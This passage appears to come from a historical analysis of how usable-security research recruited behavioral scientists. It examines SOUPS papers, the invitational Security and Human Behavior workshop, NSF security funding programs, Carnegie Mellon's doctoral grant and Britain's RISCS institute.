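FC can't serve as a control group either. Chen and Yan chose it partly because it had also encouraged interdisciplinary work from the beginning, so the comparison can't show what effect that encouragement has. The two conferences also differ in subject and age, and FC's five most cited papers are all about Bitcoin.

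SOUPS papers did attract attention, averaging 96 citations against 78 for FC. The most cited, a study of whether people notice and understand the permissions that Android apps request, had 1,507. A paper on a game that teaches people to recognize phishing had 786. Chen and Yan also report that single-author SOUPS papers averaged 157 citations, more than papers by teams of any size they compared, but there were only six. Citations measure how much other researchers used or mentioned a paper, so even a flawed study can have many.

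### How many authors were behavioral scientists

Chen and Yan recorded the authors' gender (35% of SOUPS authors were women, compared with 13% at FC) but not their disciplines. The network of 1,069 authors could have the same shape whether all of them were computer scientists or half were psychologists. To measure recruitment, someone would have to look up each author's training and count the papers that crossed disciplines. It would also help to know whether the psychologists had worked on security before their first SOUPS paper.

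The other evidence is weak, but it mostly suggests that computing dominated. In a blog post labeled *SOUPS* (2010), a newcomer estimated that about 200 people attended that year, mostly from human-computer interaction and computer science. USENIX listed the educational backgrounds of four speakers on the twentieth-anniversary panel. Three had trained mainly in computer science, and the fourth, Cranor, had a doctorate in engineering and policy. None listed a degree in psychology, though Robert Biddle used methods from the field and was a professor of cognitive science as well as computer science. But panels of founders favor the earliest participants, who in 2005 were mostly engineers.

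Researchers in human-computer interaction have borrowed from psychology for decades, and many of them know how to run experiments on people. SOUPS may therefore have acquired behavioral methods without recruiting many behavioral scientists, much as the economics workshop got economic ideas from a small number of economists. Whether that was good enough depends on the quality of the studies.

### Theory and samples

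Kaur and colleagues examined 96 of their 557 papers in depth and found that 78% of those used no theory to design the research or explain the results. A theory lets researchers predict what will happen in cases they haven't studied. Adams and Sasse interviewed employees at only two companies, but they attributed the trouble with numbered passwords to memory interference, an explanation that predicts similar trouble wherever people must repeatedly replace one secret with a similar one.

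The 78% is not an estimate for the field as a whole, because half of the 96 papers dealt with experts such as software developers and system administrators, who were the subject of only 9% of the 557. Some questions also need no theory. For example, a company can find out whether customers notice a new warning by showing it to them. The criticism is more serious for studies that cite a theoretical method but don't complete it. Many papers cited grounded theory, a procedure for building a theory from interviews and observations, but the research ended before it had produced one.

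Kaur and colleagues also found that papers about experts commonly treated human error as a root cause to eliminate. Safety scientists, who study accidents in industries that have investigated them for much longer, gave up that view. They now assume that people will make mistakes and look for systems that stay safe when they do. Adams and Sasse had made a similar point about employees in 1999, so researchers apparently did not apply the lesson about users well to administrators.

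Another problem is that researchers mostly studied whoever was easy to reach, which meant people in the United States and Europe. *How the Future Works at SOUPS* (Suray, Klemmer et al., 2024) cites a similar finding from Hasegawa and colleagues' 2023 review of 715 papers. Papers often failed to report who the participants were, and those that did relied heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

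Where a study's participants live can change its conclusion. *Prototyping Usable Privacy and Security Systems* reports interviews with twelve researchers who build and test such systems. Several of them disagreed about "shoulder surfing," which means watching someone type a PIN or password in order to steal it. One interviewee called the problem "hugely overblown." Another said that it may seem unimportant in the United States and Europe but is a real problem in India, where three people may be standing right behind you at a cash machine. A researcher who tests only Americans can't find out how serious the problem is in India.

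Western samples are a common weakness in psychology too, so hiring more psychologists would not have fixed the problem. Such samples matter less in a study of how Americans read American privacy notices, for example. They become a problem when authors write about "users" in general or leave out the information readers need to judge for themselves.

### What became of "future work"

Research papers often end by suggesting future studies. If a field builds on its own results, later studies should take up some of these suggestions. Suray and colleagues found 129 suggestions in 26 of the 27 papers from SOUPS 2019, then looked through 978 publications that cited the papers. Seven of these publications had taken up a total of eight suggestions, about 6% of the 129.

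Many suggestions were hard to act on. Suray and colleagues classed 31 as broad or ambiguous and another 31 as too large for a single study. One paper called for research to "design optimal systems to induce best behavior." The suggestions that researchers took up tended to be modest, such as repeating a study with a wider range of people. For example, one paper compared how Americans and Indians share security advice and called for more research on the difference. Another team then studied how older adults in India rely on the people around them for help with security. In eight other cases, researchers had said they would do the follow-up themselves, but none of those plans was among the suggestions taken up.

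The 6% figure probably understates influence. Suray and colleagues counted a suggestion only when later authors followed it closely and acknowledged it. Many more publications pursued a similar question without saying where it came from. The study also found six replications, four of which nobody had suggested, and several studies that reused a questionnaire on security attitudes from one of the 2019 papers. One researcher, a master's student, did most of the sorting, usually from the title, the abstract and the passage containing the citation. The study covers one year of one conference and does not compare it with another field, where the figure might be just as low. Researchers seem to build on earlier SOUPS work, but they use its methods and findings more readily than they follow its suggestions.

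### Complaints about the community's norms

Asked about what reviewers expect, one of the twelve interviewees complained that the community wants to evaluate everything, even when getting a new system to work is a large part of the achievement. The same person found the field "not very imaginative," and another agreed that it doesn't value research about worlds that do not exist yet. Realistic tests are also hard to arrange, because companies fear what an observer might find and banks won't let researchers install experimental hardware on their cash machines.

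Other interviewees thought standards were too low. One had reviewed papers whose authors saw no reason to leave the laboratory, since so many people had published laboratory studies before them. Another said that security data from 12 to 20 users had "no value." A third noted that five papers on the same kind of system could each use a different test, so that nobody could say which system was best.

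Because these complaints conflict, making all reviewers stricter or more lenient would satisfy only one side. Setting different expectations for different kinds of paper would make more sense. An early prototype could be accepted with a small laboratory test if its authors claimed little for it, while a claim that a system protects people in daily life would require evidence from daily life. The interviewers recommend something close to this. Their sample is clearly slanted, because they chose people who build prototypes and had published them. Such people will notice obstacles to prototypes more than, for instance, a psychologist who found the reviewers ignorant of statistics and never came back.

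Several interviewees also thought that researchers cared more about publishing than about whether their work was used, and one said that few researchers deploy working systems. One exception is the click-on-a-photograph system from the first SOUPS paper session, which the interview study lists among the academic designs that inspired Android's lock patterns.

Relations with social scientists also remain unsettled. A workshop at the 2026 symposium, nexus Institut's *Human-Centred Security Meets Social Sciences* (2026), invited security researchers and social scientists to describe their failures and successes in working together. Its organizers observe that security researchers often borrow interviews, surveys and ethnography from the social sciences, but that the two groups still think about research differently. One accepted paper raises the question of how researchers feel about using methods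 and theories that they "(probably) did not fully or correctly understand." In 2003, the participants at CHI had also recommended discussing such differences openly.

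## The invitational Workshop on Security and Human Behavior

The Workshop on Security and Human Behavior (SHB) brings together about 50 researchers by invitation for two days each year, and none of them has to write anything new. It can therefore reach a psychologist who has never written about security. That psychologist would have little reason to attend SOUPS, where the main way onto the program is a refereed paper. SHB's organizers credit the workshop with many new collaborations, but they name none in their announcements, and the most obvious candidate almost certainly began before the first meeting.

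### The first guest list

SHB first met at MIT on June 30 and July 1, 2008, just after that year's economics workshop. *Security and Human Behavior Workshop* (Blaze, 2008) names Anderson, Schneier, Acquisti and George Loewenstein, a behavioral economist at Carnegie Mellon, as the organizers. BT, Google, Microsoft, the encryption company PGP, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cambridge sponsored the workshop.

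The organizers wanted to cover much more than usability. In their announcement, SHB (2008), they proposed to discuss why a key symbol in a web browser makes people feel safer than they are, why societies overreact to terrorism, and whether the need to detect lies helped drive human evolution. They also published the names and affiliations of 45 people who had agreed to come.

| Main field | People |
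|---|---|
| Computing and computer security | 19 |
| Psychology and decision research | 7 |
| Economics and business | 6 |
| Policy and government | 4 |
| Sociology | 2 |
| Criminology, political science, philosophy and law | 4 (one each) |
| Other (a magician, a photographer and a reporter) | 3 |

Some of these labels are debatable. Acquisti appears under economics although he had also trained in security, and Loewenstein could just as well count as a decision researcher. But the social scientists, philosopher and law professor together were as many as the computing people, which was unusual for a security meeting. The National Science Foundation (2013), which later paid for some participants' travel, described an even split between social scientists and computer scientists as one of SHB's goals.

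Most of the computing researchers on the list already belonged to existing circles. Anderson, Camp, Schechter, Schneier and Tygar had all organized or spoken at the first economics workshop, and Cranor, Sasse and Whitten had written for the 2003 workshop at CHI. If SHB recruited anyone to the subject, it was probably people from outside computing, such as Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his research on facial expressions and lying.

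### Why the workshop is small

Everyone who attends SHB must take part in the discussion. The National Science Foundation's *Travel* (2025), a summary of a grant for student travel, calls this the workshop's first rule. The rule largely determines the workshop's size. According to a 2019 post in Schneier's *Entries Tagged "security conferences"*, two days have room for eight 90-minute panels of six people each, or 48 speakers. The program in *Schedule* (2025) also has eight sessions and 48 speakers.

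With 100 participants, each panel would need about 12 speakers. Even at six minutes each, their talks would take 72 of the 90 minutes and leave 18 for discussion. The organizers could run two sessions at once instead, but then the psychologists might go to one room and the engineers to the other.

The talks have become shorter since the early years. Schneier (2012), in *Security and Human Behavior (SHB 2012)*, wrote that each speaker had ten minutes and each panel had six or seven speakers. That left only 20 to 30 minutes for discussion. Two years later the limit was five to seven minutes, according to Schneier (2014), in *Security and Human Behavior (SHB 2014)*, which leaves a six-person panel 48 to 60 minutes. Schneier (2023), in *Security and Human Behavior (SHB) 2023*, wrote that short talks also keep speakers away from the "boring details" of their work, and that the mixed audience discourages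 jargon. But those details often include the sample and the controls, so listeners have to ask about them or read the paper.

Jargon was a problem from the start. Michael Roe, a Microsoft researcher who spoke at the first meeting, recalled in *Trip Report* (Roe, 2008) that the organizers had asked speakers to explain terms that people in other fields might not know, such as "phishing" and "cognitive dissonance." One participant wanted the group to write a glossary.

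The seating at the 2008 workshop helped participants mix. The room had too few audience chairs for everyone, so speakers traded seats with the next panel after each session. In *Security and Human Behaviour 2008*, Stajano (2008) called this a clever way to keep people from sitting with their own discipline. Participants also had long breaks and three receptions, and by Stajano's account they talked to almost everyone. When SHB moved online in 2020 and 2021, the organizers used random breakout rooms during the breaks.

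SHB publishes no proceedings, so participants are free to publish elsewhere, as they are at the economics workshop. They can present unfinished work or a favorite older project, so the audience may hear little that is new. Blaze reported that speakers in 2008 mostly gave overviews of their fields or described work they had already published.

People who weren't invited can still follow much of the discussion. Anderson posted summaries of the talks on his research group's blog during the sessions, and Blaze recorded the audio. An archive at Cambridge, *Workshop on Security and Human Behaviour*, links to papers and notes for every meeting up to 2023. Speakers could keep a talk private, as when Blaze asked Anderson in 2011 not to write up a talk that would later appear as a paper.

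### What the disciplines taught one another

Roe's report includes a good example of the kind of criticism that a mixed audience can offer. Anderson and Tyler Moore had found that people's ability to recognize phishing was correlated with their scores on two questionnaires by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. One measures empathy (EQ) and the other an interest in how systems work (SQ). Participants pointed out that people with high SQ scores might simply have read more about phishing in computer magazines, and suggested controlling for gender and computing education. They also recommended estimating both effects in one equation,

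$$X = -a\,\mathrm{EQ} + b\,\mathrm{SQ} + c$$

where $X$ is the person's phishing score, rather than using a separate equation for each questionnaire.

Separate equations can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose each point of SQ adds 0.1 to the phishing score, EQ has no effect, and people with one more point of EQ tend to have half a point less SQ. An equation with EQ alone would then show each point of EQ lowering the score by 0.05. With both measures in the equation, the estimate for EQ would be about zero. Roe doesn't record who made the suggestion, so it may have come from another computer scientist.

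Another idea seems to have traveled from psychology to security. Computer security experts like to layer several defenses so that an attacker has to get past all of them. At the 2008 meeting, someone objected that three police officers who could each stop a crime may all leave it to the others. If each officer independently acts 90% of the time, all three fail only once in 1,000 cases. If each acts only 50% of the time because the others are there, all three fail in one case out of eight, which is worse than a single officer who acts 90% of the time and fails in one case out of ten.

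Stuart Schechter, who had spoken in 2008, made a similar argument about security software in 2011. According to Anderson's notes in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Security and Human Behaviour 2011* (2011), Schechter warned that an extra protection can make people careless about more important ones. He may have picked this up at SHB, but diffusion of responsibility is a standard topic in social psychology, and Varian had analyzed free riding among defenders, a related problem, at the economics workshop in 2002.

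The first meeting also had weaknesses that discussion did not fix. Several speakers claimed people worry too little about online fraud, but none gave figures on how common it was, so Roe wondered whether people were right not to worry. Several participants wanted the next workshop to focus on one problem, such as phishing, but the organizers kept almost the same eight broad topics in 2009.

### Did people start working together?

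Schneier wrote in 2023 that people who met at the workshop had gone on to do new interdisciplinary research, and that methods had moved between fields through connections made there. The announcement for the latest meeting, SHB's *Security and Human Behavior 2026* (2026), also says the discussions often lead to joint projects. The organizers are well placed to know who met whom, but they have a reason to remember the successes, and their accounts don't establish that SHB caused the research.

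Acquisti and Loewenstein are a natural pair to check because they come from different fields and both gave talks in 2008 that closely resemble their later joint papers. Loewenstein described two online surveys that asked the same questions about socially disapproved behavior. People revealed more on a site that looked like a joke than on one that looked like an official university site, although joke sites generally offer weaker privacy guarantees. This work appears to be part of *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011), a paper in a consumer research journal.

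Acquisti talked about giving people a choice between an anonymous $10 gift card and a $12 card that identified them. Someone who values anonymity at more than $2 should prefer the $10 card, regardless of which card they start with. But the card people received first influenced their choice, so they didn't seem to have a fixed price for privacy. The following year, a draft of *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2009) reported the same kind of inconsistency.

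Both studies therefore existed by the time SHB first met. Acquisti and Loewenstein also worked at the same university and had organized the workshop together, so it cannot have introduced them. Acquisti had used behavioral methods even earlier. *When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007) reported an experiment on what people would pay to protect their personal information. Comments from the SHB audience may have improved the later papers, but researchers who already worked across disciplines created the workshop, so it was mostly a result of such work rather than its cause.

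Other partnerships also began locally. The psychologist Robert Proctor and a graduate student began a project with the computer scientist Ninghui Li and Li's student in 2012, when all four were at Purdue University. Proctor, Chong and Xiong describe it as the first of many.

A few examples of people who met at SHB and then wrote a paper together would be some evidence that the workshop leads to collaborations, but they would not prove it. A meeting of 25 computer scientists and 25 social scientists has 625 possible pairs with one person from each field. If one pair in 100 would have teamed up within a few years anyway, about six new partnerships would follow each meeting even if the meeting caused none of them. The one-in-100 rate is made up, but it could be realistic for people the organizers chose for their shared interests.

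SHB's participant lists would allow a better test. A researcher could take pairs of people who had never written together and attended in the same year, and compare them with similar pairs who attended in different years. This would still be weaker than an experiment that randomly assigned who met whom.

### Who came back

Blaze's list of speakers for 2008 contains 20 people from computing and 20 from other fields. According to the program in *Security and Human Behavior 2009* (Blaze, 2009), 19 of the 20 from computing spoke again the next year, but only six of the others did. Some of the others, such as the magician and the photographer, were unlikely to become regulars, and the organizers may not have invited everyone back. The organizers also brought in new social scientists, including the psychologists Mark Levine and Chris Cocking.

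Still, over those two years a stable group of security researchers listened to a changing group of outsiders. That is a good way for security researchers to learn some psychology, but a less promising way to recruit psychologists, who would have to stay long enough to take up the subject. A few did keep coming. Richard John, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, spoke at both early meetings and was on the participant list in 2026. Loewenstein was not on the 2009 program but gave the first talk in 2018, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Security and Human Behavior 2018* (2018).

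The workshop has continued as its organizers have changed. Alice Hutchings, a criminologist at Cambridge, joined them for the 2022 meeting. Anderson died unexpectedly in March 2024. Schneier hosted the next meeting at Harvard that June, and Kami Vaniea, a usable security researcher, took over the live notes, according to *Security and Human Behavior (SHB) 2024* (Schneier, 2024). Frank Stajano brought the workshop back to Cambridge in 2025. Schneier, Acquisti and Anthony Vance organized the nineteenth meeting, held at Virginia Tech's campus near Washington in May 2026.

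### The price of a closed list

In 2012 Schneier told a participant that SHB was the best conference he attended all year. The participant replied, "Of course it is. You've specifically invited everyone you want to listen to." Schneier said this was basically correct.

He also regularly describes most participants as "individually interdisciplinary." Such people improve the discussion because they can translate for everyone else. But a psychologist who already works with engineers least needs to be introduced to them. The organizers' preference for these guests probably improves the workshop but reduces how much it adds to the field.

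Invitations can also miss people whom the organizers don't know. Gadi Evron had been researching the psychology of security for about two years when he came across a post about SHB in January 2009, almost seven months after the first meeting. In *Security Psychology* (Evron, 2009), he told a security mailing list that he was delighted, since the conference meant he hadn't wasted those two years. The public notes helped him find the community, but only after he had missed the first meeting. A commenter on Schneier's 2012 post complained that the workshop had no police or private security professionals, who might have known more about offline crime.

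Money is a smaller obstacle. The 2026 fee was $425, or $150 for doctoral students and researchers without funding, and participants with grants could pay $720 to help cover other people's travel. The National Science Foundation gave $10,000 in 2013 for students and social science faculty, and $5,000 in 2025 for about five students. The 2025 student grants also made the workshop slightly more open, because students at any American university could apply for one by writing to Schneier.

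The organizers have good reason to keep SHB at about 50 people, because a larger workshop would have to give up either having everyone participate or most of the discussion. Demand seems to exceed the available places. The day before Anderson died, he and Schneier were discussing how to fit in everyone who had registered for the 2024 meeting.

But a small meeting doesn't need a closed list. The organizers of the first economics workshop wanted an even smaller meeting and still issued an open call. SHB could do the same by reserving ten of its 50 places for applicants who have never attended, with preference for social scientists who have no partner in security. The discussions might be slightly worse, since some newcomers would know little about the subject, but the organizers would meet people like Evron while those people were still looking for colleagues.

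## Government grants and doctoral training in the United States and Britain

Psychologists and engineers who met at workshops still needed money to run studies together. A small research grant from the cybersecurity program of the National Science Foundation (NSF) could be worth $500,000 over three years, enough to employ a doctoral student and pay for experiments. Grants of this size, along with government-funded doctoral programs, let some researchers make human behavior in security their main job. It is much harder to tell how many of them came from outside the field.

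### Behavioral research in a computing program

NSF opened its first cybersecurity program, Trusted Computing, in the fall of 2001. It received about 140 proposals and funded about 37 of them with just under $5 million, or roughly $135,000 each (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)*, 2023).

The next program, NSF's *Cyber Trust*, was much larger. Its 2004 call for proposals offered $30 million and "strongly encouraged" projects that included behavioral and social science. NSF wanted this research because people found many promising security technologies too time-consuming or too slow, and so made little use of them. NSF also noted that the costs of insecure designs fall on users rather than producers, much as Anderson had argued in 2001.

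Encouragement alone did not achieve much. When NSF sorted its 2004 awards by subject, it marked only five of the 35 Cyber Trust awards as multidisciplinary. These included a Yale project on the economics of security, a Michigan State project that tried to get consumers to protect their home computers, and a Purdue study of how visually impaired people judge risk online. The labels describe the projects, not the training of the people who ran them, so they don't show how many social scientists took part.

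NSF is divided into directorates by field, and the computing directorate ran Cyber Trust alone. All five program officers named in the call worked in that directorate. Most psychologists probably never saw the call, and those who did had reason to expect that computer scientists would judge their work.

By 2011 the program had become Trustworthy Computing, with a budget of $55 million. Farnam Jahanian, the head of NSF's computing directorate, told Congress in *Protecting Information in the Digital Age* (Jahanian, 2011) that people will ignore or get around inconvenient security mechanisms. He listed a better understanding of how people respond to security warnings among the achievements of federally funded research. NSF was also paying for studies of how teenagers and older people behave online. Some behavioral research would therefore have continued even if the social science directorate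 had never joined.

### What social scientists had to show

The directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences joined in fiscal year 2012, when NSF extended Trustworthy Computing into a shared program called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC). NSF later justified the broader approach by citing a federal research strategy from December 2011. But NSF had helped with that strategy, and SaTC began accepting proposals only weeks after it, on January 4, 2012, so the program and the strategy probably came out of the same discussions.

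The first call, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, offered up to $50 million for about 64 awards. Applicants chose one or more "perspectives," and those who chose the social, behavioral and economic one had to meet three extra criteria. Their research had to draw on and contribute to basic social science, apply to more than one security setting, and help build institutions that lead people to behave well.

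The requirement to contribute to basic science matters most for recruitment. A study of whether a red browser warning stops more people than a yellow one would help a browser company but teach psychologists very little. A stronger proposal would test a theory of why people stop noticing repeated warnings, because the theory would also apply to software updates and hospital alarms. A psychologist could publish that study in a psychology journal. A security researcher who only added a survey to an engineering project would struggle to meet the requirement.

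As a result, a useful but narrow study would score badly. It could still get money from the computing side of SaTC, which accepted experiments on people and welcomed work on the trade-off between security and usability. Usable security researchers in computer science departments could therefore apply for funding without presenting themselves as social scientists.

NSF's stated priorities favored economists over psychologists. The agency especially welcomed proposals to design incentives, markets or institutions. Proposals with the social science perspective went to its Division of Social and Economic Sciences, where a program officer chose the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts in the relevant fields, and recommended whether to fund the project. Applicants could suggest reviewers, but the officer didn't have to use them.

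This arrangement made it likely that social scientists would review social science. It was harder to predict who would review proposals that combined perspectives, because the mix of reviewers depended on the program officer. Congress later addressed the general problem in a 2022 law, listed by FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioral science societies. The law directs NSF's director to seek proposals from social scientists for interdisciplinary programs and to put social scientists on the relevant review panels. Its examples are programs other than SaTC, so it may not have changed much there.

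### Money and matchmaking

Peter Muhlberger, who managed SaTC grants for the social science directorate, advertised the new money on a mailing list in the fall of 2012. Muhlberger (2012) wrote that the program had provided more than $15 million over the past year to people in economics, psychology, sociology, political science, communication, organization science and criminology. The $15 million is 30% of the $50 million in the first call, but it includes money from the computing directorate and may cover a different twelve months.

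A little over $6 million of the $15 million went to small and medium projects. The remaining $9 million or so presumably went to the largest category, where NSF allowed up to $10 million per project and accepted social science only as part of a project with a technical or applied side. If so, most of the money for social scientists went to teams that also included engineers. Collaboration is almost certain on such teams, but a psychologist on a $10 million engineering project may have little say over the research question.

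Muhlberger also invited social scientists who had no grant and no partner. They could join a six-hour online "cyber cafe" with computer scientists, or register for SaTC's meeting of grant holders, where the program had reserved places for them. Anyone who saw the message could sign up, so this was a better way to reach strangers than the closed guest list of the Workshop on Security and Human Behavior. Muhlberger doesn't report how many signed up, or whether any of them later applied.

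Researchers who had found a partner could apply for a smaller grant meant for early ideas. NSF's *Enabling Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) CISE-SBE Interdisciplinary Collaborations* required at least one lead researcher from computing and one from the social sciences. Suggested topics included the costs and benefits of security decisions and ways to model attackers' intentions. The limit was $300,000 for two years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's notice to psychologists, *NSF Funding For Integrative Research on Behavioral Science and Cybersecurity*. That is enough for two researchers who barely know each other to find out whether they can work together, but not enough to fund a student through a doctorate.

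Some of the projects addressed gaps in research. CPS-VO's *Social, behavioral and economic science* describes a study of "social engineering," in which criminals trick people into giving them access to a secure system. According to the project's summary, little systematic research on the subject existed, although social engineering was among the most serious threats to security.

By Landwehr's count, SaTC had grown to more than 1,000 active awards worth nearly $400 million by 2022. That June, NSF marked twenty years of security funding with a panel on five areas of research. Apu Kapadia, a professor of computer science, spoke on human-centered security. The organizers still chose a computer scientist to represent research on people after ten years with the social science directorate as a partner, though one panel is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

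The partnership formally survived into 2026. That June, NSF still listed the call for SaTC 2.0, the current version, as active, with the social science directorate as one of four sponsors. The listing does not establish that funding for behavioral research held steady, because NSF may have made fewer awards in 2025 and 2026 or canceled earlier ones.

### Carnegie Mellon's doctoral program

In 2009, four years after it hosted the first SOUPS, Carnegie Mellon won an NSF grant to train doctoral students in usable privacy and security. The grant came from IGERT, an NSF-wide program for doctoral students who work across disciplines. IAPP (2009), an association for privacy professionals, announced it as a five-year award of $3 million. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the exact amount as $2,924,671 and the end date as July 2014.

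According to CUPS's *Join us!*, a page for recruits to Carnegie Mellon's usable security laboratory, students applied to an existing doctoral program and mentioned the laboratory in their personal statements. The university didn't create a new department or a separate admissions process. The laboratory's doctoral students at the time came from the Engineering and Public Policy program and the Computation, Organizations and Society program. The laboratory would also consider students from human-computer interaction, computer science and elsewhere in the university. The grant paid for fellowships, but only for US citizens and permanent residents.

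This was a sensible design, because few universities advertise jobs in usable security. A graduate with a degree in public policy or computer science can apply for jobs in that discipline and work on usable security there.

The abstract of the IGERT grant *Usable Privacy and Security* describes planned courses in security, privacy, human-computer interaction, artificial intelligence, economics and psychology to complement each student's main field. Lorrie Cranor also taught a class on usable privacy and security, which met twice a week and was listed under four course numbers. According to the syllabus, Carnegie Mellon University's *Usable Privacy and Security* (2009), security experts need to understand how people will interact with the systems they develop. That is a good reason for an engineer to take the class, but a psychologist would instead need a course on how the systems work.

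A similar NSF-funded program at the University of Illinois at Chicago paid more attention to both sides. IGERT's *New interdisciplinary courses developed* reports that professors from different disciplines jointly taught each of the program's three new courses, one on the foundations of electronic security and privacy, one on human factors, and one on public policy. Having two professors teach each course is expensive, but it lets students see where the disciplines disagree.

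Research on passwords shows why it helps to train one person in two disciplines. Many organizations require symbols or numbers in passwords, hoping to make them harder to guess. Whether this works depends on how attackers guess, which is a technical question, and on what people do when a website rejects their first choice, which has to be tested by experiment. IGERT's *Making passwords more secure and easier to remember* describes how researchers in the Carnegie Mellon program studied both questions when little was known about either.

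Assuming a doctoral student cost $60,000 a year in stipend and tuition, and all the money went to students, the grant could have paid for about 49 years of study, or roughly ten five-year doctorates. It could have reached more students by paying for only part of each doctorate. Ten is not many people, but it is a lot for a field this small. SOUPS had only 217 different authors in its first six years.

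It would be more important to know how many of these students stayed in the field and what they would have done without the grant. The abstract gives no target for its "new generation of researchers", and no evaluation seems to compare the students with similar ones who had no fellowship. The laboratory's leader had already chaired SOUPS, and students had to get into a Carnegie Mellon doctoral program in any case. So the fellowships probably changed what some good students chose to study, rather than creating many new researchers. This effect may have been stronger for students of computing and policy than for psychologists.

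### Britain's research institute

Britain's Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security (RISCS) opened in October 2012 with £3.8 million for three and a half years. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, founded it with the national research councils and the government's business department. According to GCHQ's article *UK's new Research Institute investigates the science of cybersecurity* (The Next Wave, 2012), universities had to compete by proposing research on one of two questions set by the government, "How secure is my organization?" and "How do we make better security decisions?" Four teams from seven universities won.

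| Universities | Problem | Disciplines and methods |
|---|---|---|
| University College London and Aberdeen | Why employees don't follow security rules | Studies of behavior at work, decision models |
| Imperial College, Queen Mary and Royal Holloway | How to choose defenses against an attacker | Game theory, machine learning, mathematical analysis of programs |
| Royal Holloway | How to show managers what protects their data | Art and design, network security, organizational security |
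| Newcastle and Northumbria | How to nudge people toward safer choices, such as when they use their own devices for work | Psychology, behavioral economics, computer science |

Angela Sasse, co-author of the 1999 password study, directed the institute and helped lead the University College London project. Her team planned to work with at least two major companies and collect data on employees' workload, their view of the risks and what they did. The team would use the data to build a model to help security managers weigh the burden of a rule against the protection it provides. The institute therefore offered behavioral scientists access to company staff, which a grant alone does not provide.

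The Newcastle project came closest to deliberately pairing disciplines. Newcastle University (2012) described it as joint research between computer scientists and psychologists. Aad van Moorsel, who headed Newcastle's computing school, led it with Pamela Briggs, a psychologist at Northumbria. The Imperial team's project was mathematical and needed no behavioral scientist.

In its second phase, from 2016, the institute gave practitioners more influence over what it funded. RISCS's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) describes a panel of practitioners that shaped two calls for proposals, one on helping software developers write secure code and one on helping company boards make security decisions. The call on developers grew out of a workshop with researchers and practitioners and led to the project "Motivating Jenny to Write Secure Software." Two years later, the institute brought together insurers,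 academics and security staff from the National Health Service. According to RISCS (2019), their discussions fed into a call on economic incentives.

NSF took the opposite approach. Jahanian told Congress that the agency did not prescribe an agenda and preferred to "let the best ideas surface." This suits a psychologist with a theory to test, while the British approach suits one who wants a practical problem and an organization willing to be studied. The risk in Britain is that practitioners will ask for answers to immediate problems, and a psychologist who supplies them may have little to publish in a psychology journal.

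A British project on online fraud shows how psychologists and computer scientists can divide the work. Monica Whitty of Warwick, who studies the psychology of romance scams, led a team that surveyed thousands of people and interviewed about 40 victims. The psychologists worked out the stages of a scam and the persuasion used in each. Computer scientists then looked for support for these ideas in large collections of text, including emails from people who answer scammers to waste their time. They built software that could separate scam conversations from ordinary ones. The psychologists in turn used the computer scientists' findings to write instructions that helped people recognize scams.

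The team was surprised to find that people who looked online for advice on protecting themselves were more likely to be scammed, and to be scammed again. People may start looking for advice after they lose money, so this result doesn't show that the advice did harm.

RISCS can claim only limited credit for this research because much of the funding came from outside its own budget. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the national research councils, had funded Whitty's project through a separate program before the project joined the institute in 2016. Six more projects from another EPSRC call joined in 2017, and two established researchers attached fellowships they had won elsewhere. The institute may still have improved this work by connecting the teams with one another and with practitioners.

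That money also shrank, from nearly £1.1 million a year in the first phase of RISCS to about £700,000 a year in the second. Rashid, Hankin and Schneider (2020), in *The future of the UK's Cyber Security Research Position in the World*, report that in the second phase each of Britain's four cybersecurity research institutes got about £1 million over five years for its director and running costs. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, gave each institute another £500,000 a year for projects. In 2017 RISCS spread some of the money over 11 small grants, on topics such as smart homes and security advice for small businesses.

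The institute is now called the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security. RISCS's *About Us* lists the NCSC as its funder and the University of Bristol as its home since January 2023.

Britain also paid for doctoral training on a larger scale than the Carnegie Mellon grant did. Royal Holloway had one of the first two national centres for doctoral training in cybersecurity, with ten funded places a year. By 2020 the country had four such centres, with combined funding of £17.8 million. Rashid and colleagues praise the centres for their interdisciplinary training but don't report how many students had a social science background.

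### Newcomers and established researchers

Most leaders of the first British projects had already worked on security. Since 1996, Sasse had studied why people struggle with it, according to SoS-VO's *UK Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security*. Lizzie Coles-Kemp, who led the Royal Holloway project, had co-written a paper for a security workshop in 2011. Van Moorsel already directed a center on cybercrime. The institute gave them money, colleagues and access to companies, but it didn't recruit them to the field.

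The second phase offers better candidates. Adam Joinson's project on how people understand security at different ages had a team made up mainly of behavioral and cognitive psychologists, with one computer scientist. They brought a useful idea from psychology, that people recognize a robin as a bird more readily than a penguin and may likewise regard some things as better examples of "cyber security" than others. The team therefore wanted a definition that allowed degrees of membership, which could help explain why experts and the public misunderstand each other. But Briggs, one of the project's leaders, had already worked on the Newcastle project since 2012. Some of her colleagues may have been new to security, but a list of team members doesn't show whether they were.

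Official descriptions are of little help. The University of Bristol credits RISCS with helping to change the "myth that people are the weakest link" in security, but gives no measure of how many people changed their minds after the institute opened. Sasse had argued against that view more than a decade earlier, in a 2001 paper. NCSC (2020) lists psychology, sociology and law among the disciplines at Britain's 19 recognized centers for cybersecurity research, but doesn't say how many people work in each discipline.

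The spending comparison by Rashid and colleagues comes closest to an evaluation. Two researchers searched public records for government investments in academic security research from 2012 to 2019 and checked each other's results. They found £77 million in Britain and £356 million in the United States, of which SaTC accounted for £225 million. The NCSC paid for the study, and its authors, who receive government research money themselves, recommend that Britain spend more. They write that Britain lags behind its main competitors even as a share of national income, but by their own figures the United States spent only 62% as much as Britain relative to national income. They also left out CREST, a British research center, because it mostly takes behavioral approaches to security rather than focusing on cybersecurity. The study therefore can't show how much Britain spent on bringing in behavioral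 scientists, which it was not meant to measure.

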